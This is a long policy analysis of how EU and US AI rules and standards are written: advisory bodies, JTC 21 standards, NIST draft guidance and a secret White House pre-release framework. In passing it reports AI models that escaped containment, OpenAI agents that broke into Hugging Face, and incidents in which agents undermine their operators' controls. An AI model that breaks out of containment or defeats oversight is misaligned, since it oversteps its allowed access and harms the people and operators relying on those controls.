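ECNL said that by starting late, the Forum had missed both the work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI and the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These changes were a fitting subject for the Forum, which exists to advise on implementing the Act. The groups had other chances to comment, and their letter welcomed the AI Office's occasional consultations. But they lacked a regular place in the discussion, where they could also hear what the companies were saying.

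### The Forum and the Scientific Panel so far

The Forum first met online on 19 June, according to the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026). At its second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted the rules of procedure. They elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group CDT Europe as co-chair for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics firm Starkdata as co-chair for the commercial side. The AI Office presented topics on which it might want advice, and members split into small groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* mentions no formal opinion, so there is no advice yet whose influence could be traced.

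The Commission appointed the Forum and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on the same day. The panel focuses on general-purpose models and their systemic risks, and its members serve in a personal capacity. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) reserved the right to dismiss members who stopped meeting the independence requirements.

The panel has already affected enforcement by supplying questions for the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped containment. It supplied them after a special meeting on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every such incident, any effect on the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

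The panel may have moved faster because it is about a third of the Forum's size and the incidents fell within its subject. The Forum would also have been an awkward place to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both are members. The Commission has not said which of the questions came from the panel or whether the answers were useful, so the quality of the panel's work is hard to judge.

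The European Commission blurred the difference between the two bodies in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) by promising "independent technical expertise" from both. But many of the Forum's members are there to represent an interest, and some say so. Lukáš Benzl, who chairs the Czech AI association, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Lupa.cz that he would "unsurprisingly" represent the association's members. The Forum's opinions are therefore likely to be negotiated positions.

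### How JTC 21 writes a standard

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for AI. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and the checks a system must pass before sale.

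The Act leaves a lot open on these subjects. For example, it requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but gives no threshold. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications would use the standard to learn how to check for bias and what records to keep. The standards therefore work as both evaluation and release standards, though for particular uses of AI and not for frontier models as such.

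A draft normally goes through five steps:

1. Experts in a working group write the text and try to reach consensus. In standards work, this means that no important interest keeps up a serious objection, and it does not require unanimity. At this stage, the experts speak for themselves and their employers.
2. Each national standards body consults a "mirror committee" of its own members and takes a position, which its delegation defends in JTC 21.
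3. The draft goes to public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national body, even without belonging to it, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard.
5. The Commission reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Citation is the last step, and it gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity. The Code of Practice does not offer this presumption, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

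EU law also reserves places for four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. They can join the technical discussions, with some EU funding, but cannot vote. Seven European Commission officials attend as observers and cannot vote either, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The officials explain the Act to the experts and point out problems, but do not draft the standards.

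A non-profit or small firm therefore has the most influence in the first step, where decisions depend on argument rather than votes. Taking part in the public enquiry costs less, but the enquiry comes after the experts have settled the structure of the text.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use information from a meeting. Researchers have had to count participants in other ways. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online profiles and found 143 people who said, or whose colleagues said, that they took part (*Bias baked in*, 2025). It also checked the membership lists that some national mirror committees publish. In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade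 Union Confederation (ETUC), sent members a questionnaire, and the Commission reported the main result.

| Committee | Basis of the count | People | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Online profiles | 143 | 55%, with consultancies | 9% |
| JTC 21 | Task group's questionnaire | Not given | Less than half | Not given separately |
| French mirror committee | Published list | Not given | More than half | 4% |
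| British mirror committee | Published list | 89 | More than half | 2% |
| Dutch mirror committee | Published list | 52 | 58% | Not given |

The two counts of JTC 21 differ on whether industry has a majority. Corporate Europe Observatory's sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) put it at more than 300. A consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little from it. This is a reason to suspect bias in who advertises membership online, though the campaign group saw no reason to.

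The questionnaire has its own weaknesses. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to answer it, and the Commission did not give a response rate. The Commission also reached more than half only by grouping "independents" with academics, civil society and public authorities. Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted any self-employed consultants among these independents as industry. A few months earlier, the Commission had told the campaign group that industry was still the majority.

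The published national lists are firmer evidence, and they matter more for the outcome because the national bodies vote. The British committee had two civil society members out of 89. Multinationals can also join in every country where they have an office. One anonymous expert described very similar points being made by people from seven countries who turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

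Headcounts also don't show how few people do the work. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A small group that turns up every week can therefore have more influence than its share of the seats suggests. Small Business Standards, the organisation for small firms, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups.

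The campaign group complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, asking that the Commission publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a good argument against banning people with conflicts, but a much weaker one against naming them. US agencies don't screen representatives for conflicts either, but the public knows whom each one represents.

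The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the process and reviews the substance of finished standards. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### What a year of participation costs

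Staff time is the largest expense. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting her side's feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job. Eurostat estimated the average labour cost in 2024 at €33.5 an hour in the EU and €48.2 in Belgium. At 1,700 working hours a year, one full-time post would cost about €57,000 at the EU average and €82,000 in Belgium, and an AI engineer would cost more.

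Experts typically pay for their own travel. JTC 21 held at least two plenary meetings in 2024, in Dublin and Turin. At an assumed €1,500 per multi-day trip, two trips add €3,000. This brings the total to roughly €60,000 to €85,000, plus a membership fee that varies by national body. The Belgian staff cost alone would take up over a fifth of the €366,000 a year that ETUC receives on average from the EU for standards work in all fields.

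A small developer could commit only one day a week, which would cost about €11,000 in staff time at the EU average and might be enough to follow a single standard. That would not leave time for the international committee where many of the drafts begin. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that doing both would mean doubling one's resources.

The first year is also likely to be the least productive. A source at one non-profit said it took nine months to get access to documents. If that is common, a group with a one-year grant could spend most of the year waiting for access.

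These sums are tiny for a multinational. Seven full-time employees in seven national delegations would cost about €400,000 a year at the average rate. The company also saves money if the final standard resembles its internal procedures, a return that a non-profit doesn't get.

### Delays, drafts and quality

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Early in 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. Companies had therefore spent years preparing for the rules without the standards meant to explain them, which is probably hardest on small firms without compliance staff.

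Part of the delay came from a dispute that seems to have made the standards better. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use it for the Act's quality management requirements. Other experts objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. It also defined risk as risk to the organisation, so a firm selling biased recruitment software could weigh the harm to applicants against its own lost profit.

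Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the argument delayed work on quality management for over a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and changing the rest. The Commission separately examined ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable because of the same concern about risk. An expert who sat on both committees said nobody had challenged the definition at the international level until JTC 21 had to apply it to a regulation.

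Letting more people argue about the draft clearly improved its coverage of serious risks. It is less clear who deserves the credit, because the accounts do not identify the objectors and the Commission's view would probably have prevailed at the final review anyway, though much later. The lost year does not show that wide participation is slow, since the companies' attempt to import an unsuitable standard helped to cause it. Some of the campaign group's sources suspected the companies of delaying on purpose but offered no proof.

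In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found further problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Their checklist covered, among other things, whether tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. Some faults were to be expected in unfinished drafts, but the review came nearly two years after the Commission's request, and companies can't carry out requirements written at the wrong level of detail.

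Following a standard may not produce the outcome it is meant to secure. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave the example of a company that takes every prescribed step to find bias in its data and still sells a system that discriminates. Giving civil society more seats would not necessarily fix this, because part of the difficulty is designing a test for whether a system respects a right.

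In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC moved to speed up the work by asking JTC 21 to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts and by cutting the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. The plan also favoured people whose employers could already afford to keep them active, though outsiders could still comment at public enquiry. The Commission's final review will allow some comparison between these six standards and those that whole working groups wrote. That comparison will have to account for the six having already been among the most delayed.

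## Draft AI testing guidance published for comment by the US standards institute

NIST usually allows six weeks to three months for comments on draft AI guidance, and its staff then decide what to revise. Because the guidance is voluntary, they almost certainly have no legal duty to respond to the comments.

NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful models, is the best example of the process because two full drafts are public. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, and lists five main changes. It does not connect any change to a comment or mention requests that NIST turned down.

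### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. NIST's July 2024 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, told developers to release weights "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". It also warned that developers who share weights have far fewer ways to monitor and respond to misuse.

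The January 2025 draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), dropped both passages. It suggests that developers first consider offering a model through an API, which lets people use the model while it stays on the developer's own computers, and then publish the weights once they understand the model's effects. It keeps a reminder that publishing the weights is very hard to reverse. It also advises developers of open-weight models to keep a channel for reports of misuse and work with the websites that host the models.

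This made the guidance easier to carry out. The first draft told developers who couldn't monitor their users to consider other "mechanisms" without specifying any, whereas even a small team can run a reporting channel. But the second draft no longer sets a specific condition for the one kind of release that a developer can't undo.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, commented in September 2024 and later announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The announcement did not list them, so it is only modest evidence that the group's comments influenced NIST.

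The second draft also states that it applies to marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond the tools people already have. This was mostly a change of emphasis, because the first draft had already told developers to compare models with existing tools. Measuring marginal risk helps developers of open-weight models that are less capable than the best closed ones, and it keeps information that anyone could find with a search engine from counting against a model in a test.

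Using the tools people already have as the baseline is a weakness because those tools include earlier models. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory step by two percentage points over the previous model. After five releases the chance would have risen by ten points, although every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. Fixing the baseline at a given date would avoid this, but neither draft does so.

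### The duties of different parties

Both drafts focus on a model's initial developer. The first covered other parties in a short passage, while the second describes the roles of eight groups, including cloud companies, model-hosting websites, firms that adapt models, app stores and outside evaluators. A hosting website, for example, can adopt terms of service against misuse and monitor for violations. The second draft covers risks better as a result, because a developer may never learn what others build with its model.

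The second draft removed civil society organisations from the list of parties with a role. It still tells developers to encourage findings from them, so the removal probably has little practical effect.

The draft guidance now says that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. Smaller developers needed something like this because the full set of practices includes outside testing teams, bounties for finding flaws and regular public reports. But they could also use it as an excuse to skip practices their models need, since a model's ability to help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on its developer's size.

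### How developers measure the risk

The largest improvement is a new appendix on what tests can prove. It classifies tests by their setting, how they are graded, how much the model does on its own and how closely the task resembles real misuse. For example, a test may have the model answer fixed questions or have novices try a harmless laboratory procedure with its help. According to the appendix, a task distantly related to misuse is useful only where "large error is acceptable".

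The second draft also tells developers to compare their test results with what happened after similar models were released and to record, where they can, whether earlier predictions came true. This should make tests more likely to measure what they are meant to measure. NIST added long appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, two of the most serious risks.

Parts of the measurement appendix are already dated, though its classification of tests should remain useful for longer than its examples. The examples of question-and-answer tests include MMLU and GPQA, two public benchmarks on which leading models now score close to the maximum.

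Several other clauses became weaker, and NIST's list of main changes mentions none of them:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Set a threshold for each likely kind of misuse | Consider risk in light of the organisation's "risk tolerances" |
| A release whose risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| No adequate safeguards | Change the plan or do not develop the model | Change the plan, with a delay if necessary |
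| Withdrawing a released model | If it shows "significant" misuse risk | If it shows "sufficiently extreme" misuse risk |
| Red teams (people who try to defeat the safeguards) | Use independent outside experts | Treat independence as one factor in choosing them |

The second draft kept some references to stopping work. Its table of safeguards has a heading about ceasing to develop a model, and it includes guidance that a developer should "adjust or halt" its work on learning of a higher risk of theft.

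The loss of the thresholds probably matters most. A company that has not set a limit before testing will judge the risk after seeing the results, perhaps with a launch date already announced. In NIST's defence, nobody had a reliable way to turn test scores into a probability of harm, and an invented threshold can look more scientific than it is. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to decide in advance what risk they would not accept, despite the same difficulty.

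### Whose comments had an effect

SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies in software and information, commented on the first draft and asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for them (SIIA, 2024). The first draft had already called its objectives aspirational. NIST deleted the word from the second draft but added a footnote acknowledging that some objectives may be out of reach with current science, in which case the practices may only help a developer make progress. SIIA therefore got much of what it wanted without the label. The footnote is honest about the state of testing, but it also gives developers a ready explanation for falling short.

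In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the policy think tank IAPS proposed reordering the seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to the aftermath of an incident. NIST kept the objectives in much the same order and added a diagram that places them along the life cycle. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the advocacy group Center for AI Policy welcomed the added detail on timelines, which it said matched its earlier feedback.

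In *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked for a way to report incidents after release. NIST had already told developers in the first draft to report misuse to incident databases, and in the second it added a process for handling concerns from the public. The think tank also asked NIST to cover systems of several AI agents, in which misuse of one agent can spread to others. The main text of the second draft doesn't address this risk, and the omission has become more serious as companies have deployed such systems.

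MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) accepted the focus on misuse but noted the need for later guidance on accidents and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Both drafts exclude accidental harm. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These cover part of what MIRI wanted, but there is no sign that its comment prompted them. They built on a workshop in May that, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), drew more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a recent executive order tells agencies to use instead of "artificial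 intelligence".)

These matches are weaker evidence than the best ones for the EU Code, whose drafters explained many of their changes. Comments probably still made NIST AI 800-1 easier to use, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they also led NIST to drop the thresholds or whether its staff changed their minds on their own.

### What became of NIST AI 800-1

The second draft appeared on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. NIST still kept the consultation open until 15 March, and non-profits continued to respond. Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025) commented for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CDT (2025) commented on civil liberties grounds, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, submitted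 *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025).

NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, ends with the close of the second consultation. Comments from that consultation have therefore had no visible effect on the text. Developers can still use the January 2025 draft, but nobody has corrected or updated it.

### NIST AI 800-2 and NIST AI 200-2

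CAISI based NIST AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, partly on its experience testing frontier models with leading US AI organisations. These organisations had therefore helped to shape the subject before anyone else saw a draft. According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators following the draft should begin by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. The draft recommends benchmarks for structured tasks with checkable answers, and warns that they work less well where people interact with the model or judgments are subjective.

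When it invited comments, CAISI said that it "does not plan to publish this feedback", according to NIST. The comments from Princeton University and from EPIC and its partners are public because the organisations released them. A company could keep its requests private by emailing them to CAISI and not releasing them. Anyone can ask for the emails under the Freedom of Information Act, but that takes time, and the emails may arrive too late for others to answer a bad argument.

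NIST had been more open two years earlier. In a notice on four other AI drafts, NIST (2024) promised to post all relevant comments online. The NIST page for one of these drafts lists every submission by name, including those from private individuals, the campaign group Control AI and trade associations such as the Business Roundtable.

NIST AI 200-2 falls between these two policies. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the agency "may release comments". TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method that an organisation uses to design its own assessment. The organisation chooses "events", such as tests or trials with users, that produce data on the qualities it cares about. A hospital and a bank could both use the method, but two hospitals might design such different assessments that nobody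 could compare their results.

NIST also told commenters that its staff may use AI to summarise their submissions. This would save time for a small team, but a summary could leave out a point that only one person raised.

By early December 2026, neither document seemed to have been revised. This is unsurprising for NIST AI 200-2, since comments closed only in October. Comments on NIST AI 800-2 closed eight months ago, and without a revision or a list of commenters, outsiders cannot tell who commented or how much the comments influenced the guidance.

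### Zero drafts and the frontier risk standard

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the writing of formal standards and let more people take part. The agency collects suggestions from anyone interested and turns them into a "zero draft", a thorough first version of a standard, which it then submits to a standards body. According to NIST, the public can comment on the choice of topics, an outline and successive drafts. Organisations can also offer to host listening sessions, and all submissions become part of the public record.

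Publishing the draft for comment gives a small non-profit a chance to influence the text's structure before the formal committee meets, which outsiders rarely had in the EU's standards process. But the committee can still rewrite everything, and a group without the staff to follow the committee's work may lose any influence it had on the draft.

The pilot has not been especially fast. NIST chose two topics, documentation and testing. It took comments on an outline for the testing standard until September 2025 (NIST, 2025), but ten months later the project page still listed only an outline for that standard. The documentation draft appeared in July 2026, more than a year after the pilot began, with comments due in September.

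The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by large AI developers, asked for the testing standard to include a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models. It argued that software for finding pneumonia in X-rays has a narrow task and well-understood risks, while nobody can list in advance everything a general model might do. It recommended drawing on testing practices that it had documented with its member companies. The technical point is sound, but a standard that starts from the companies' existing practices may have the same gaps as those practices.

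The following June, a separate project began at INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to help write INCITS 594, a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI. The announcement quoted the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, who was due to moderate a public panel on the project with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The Forum is prominent in the project, but the announcement doesn't show who has a vote or who will write the text.

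### The AI Safety Institute Consortium

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 to bring outside organisations into its research on AI measurement. The consortium started with about 200 members and grew to more than 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. A federal advisory committee, by contrast, must let the public inspect its minutes.

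The consortium's treatment of civil society drew criticism from the start. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes a November 2023 planning workshop at which NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro, who works for the research institute Data & Society, asked that every group address civil society's concerns, because bias can affect any kind of test. NIST did not take up the request, and the proposed group became one on safety and security. This is one participant's account, and it doesn't establish why NIST made the change.

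In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a stronger focus on innovation and adoption. NIST announced six task groups. The one with "bias" in its title works with an intelligence research agency to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Another develops tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, so it may be able to consider some of Oduro's concerns. By October the group was called the NIST SI Consortium, and ExecutiveGov reported that one of its task groups had given feedback on the new incident practices.

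Membership suits companies better than advocacy groups. NIST (2026) asks applicants what technical expertise, products, data or models they will contribute, which a developer can answer more easily than a tenants' union can. Members normally sign a research agreement, and individuals cannot join. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe the consortium in public only in a prescribed paragraph, and those planning an opinion piece are to send NIST the text for clearance. These limits matter little to a company, but an advocacy group's influence comes mainly from public criticism, and it may have to choose between that and membership.

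### Writing guidance with the people who run the tests

NIST has good reason to work closely with AI companies, since public comment could not replace the experience of testing their models. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Developers often supply models with some safeguards removed, including unreleased models, so that officials can see what the models can do. By the time of these agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, although it has since stopped publishing its model assessments.

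Cooperation can also produce new tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center. Scale keeps the questions private. It tested about 30 frontier models, and the best were right about 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they identified a question as one that could have a harmful use.

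Scale's research lead said the team also wanted to study how much a model could help a novice. By the reasoning of NIST's January 2025 appendix, a score on 600 questions is weak evidence of that, because no novice takes part in the test. Outsiders could raise this kind of objection knowing only the method, if they had a chance to comment on it. NIST is now giving them that chance with the center's draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

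## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

In August 2026, after talks with a few developers, the White House finished a framework for government review of the most capable AI models before release. It settled the framework in private while NIST was asking the public how to test AI models. Companies join voluntarily, but the framework is the closest thing the United States has to a federal release standard. The administration does not appear to have published it, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the briefings.

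### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The benchmarks measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies.

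Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will be covered. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. Early access might let a partner such as a bank or power company find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get the model. The order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does.

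The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing, but events that month made the process look less voluntary. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also agreed, at the government's request, to limit its next models to partners that officials had vetted. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the non-profit's lawsuit to obtain the framework's text. By August, developers deciding whether to volunteer had reason to think that refusing could harm their business.

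### Talks with companies

Companies had seen a draft of the order before Trump signed it. He postponed the signing in May, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks had reportedly objected to the order, while OpenAI was said to support it. The signed order gave the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*.

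This is the clearest change that outsiders can trace. Its timing suggests that the objections had some effect, though the reports do not show that anyone asked for 30 days. Thirty days delays useful products less and is probably enough to run automated cyber tests, but it leaves little time for a trial with human participants or for repeating a test that went wrong.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Politico. A White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" industry partners. These consultations probably broke no US rule on consultation, because voluntary guidance and advice from individual companies are exempt.

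At a briefing on 4 August, officials told invited companies that they would keep the framework private and hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The text does not seem to be classified. In an Axios report quoted by Protect Democracy, an unnamed official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

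Some of the framework's contents leaked. It covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The definitions may be in the classified benchmarks. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs every use, and the developer's employees would have restricted access to it. Open models are exempt, but officials told companies that they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

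Requests for the text began almost at once. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its approach to restricting models. Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that it was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking about industry's influence on it. There was no sign of a release by early December.

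Outsiders also lost a source of test results. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Outsiders could have compared those assessments with the classified reviews.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes:

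- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the team's and the auditor's reports

Outsiders can at least read and criticise these commitments. But the accord gives little detail on which tests a model must pass or what result should delay a release, and it leaves the signatories to "meet regularly to establish standards". Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would put many of the same principles into law.

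On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Trump promised it would work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. He did not say in the announcement how a group could ask for a meeting, or whether the Force would take written comments or publish them.

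According to the Wall Street Journal, the Force's charter leaves the management of AI's risks primarily to industry. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* names Sacks, who had objected to the draft order, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as the outside participants. Neither represents consumers or a public interest group.

The Force first met in October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that some of the Force's members met the six signatories on 3 December and set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company will hire an auditor by the end of the year and have "minimum internal standards" for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no public sign of similar meetings with consumer or public interest groups, although officials may have held some privately.

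If the 120 days began with the announcement, the Force's report is due on 1 February, the day after the companies' standards should be in place. Groups that officials consult only for the report will therefore be too late to influence the first version of those standards.

### The case for secrecy

The White House has given no detailed public defence of keeping the framework private, and it did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, though several are plausible.

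Secrecy protects the tests from developers as well as attackers. A developer that had seen the questions could train its model to answer them badly, because a low score keeps a model out of the review. Publishing the exact threshold would similarly tempt developers to stop just below it.

A public comment period as long as the one for NIST AI 200-2 would have taken up nearly all of the 60 days that agencies had for the whole framework. Officials also had some reason to hurry, because during those 60 days OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The time pressure explains why officials did not consult the public before August, but not why the finished text is still secret, since they could have published it in August and revised it after hearing comments.

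Companies may also be more candid in private. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model will hesitate to report it if competitors or journalists might find out, so the order promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property. This is a reason to keep a company's disclosures secret, but developers can be just as candid if the framework itself is published.

### The case against it

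The most immediate problem is unpredictability. De Mooy argued that a developer should know before it finishes training a model whether the government will want to review it. A company that takes part can ask officials, but its customers and investors can't. The five senators warned that a "black-box" process could drive customers to Chinese models if American ones might suddenly become unavailable, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models makes this worry realistic, although it resulted from export controls and happened before the framework existed.

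Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. If testers give a model poor tools or too few attempts, it may score below the threshold and escape review, although a patient attacker could get much more out of it. Independent researchers could spot this flaw from a description of the method. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) pointed out that an error may go unnoticed because the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models reach it.

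Critics also expect secrecy to help the largest companies. The 28 organisations argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the text only with those companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out of the talks. Semafor reported that companies outside the briefings might decline the review because they know too little about it. They would then miss any commercial benefit of telling customers the government had examined their model.

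The size of this advantage is uncertain. The large developers also bear most of the burden, since their models are the most likely to be covered and to wait up to 30 days. Open-source developers are exempt for now, so they lose less by not knowing the rules, but that would change if officials extended the framework to open models after hearing mainly from companies that sell closed ones.

### What officials could publish

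The critics accept some secrecy. The coalition's letter allows for withholding parts of the framework for security or confidentiality, and the senators asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

Export controls show how the government can publish thresholds while keeping its methods of assessing danger classified. For decades, as De Mooy explained, the US government has published thresholds for products with both civilian and military uses, based on measures such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware. A company can compare its product with the published figure to know whether the rules apply.

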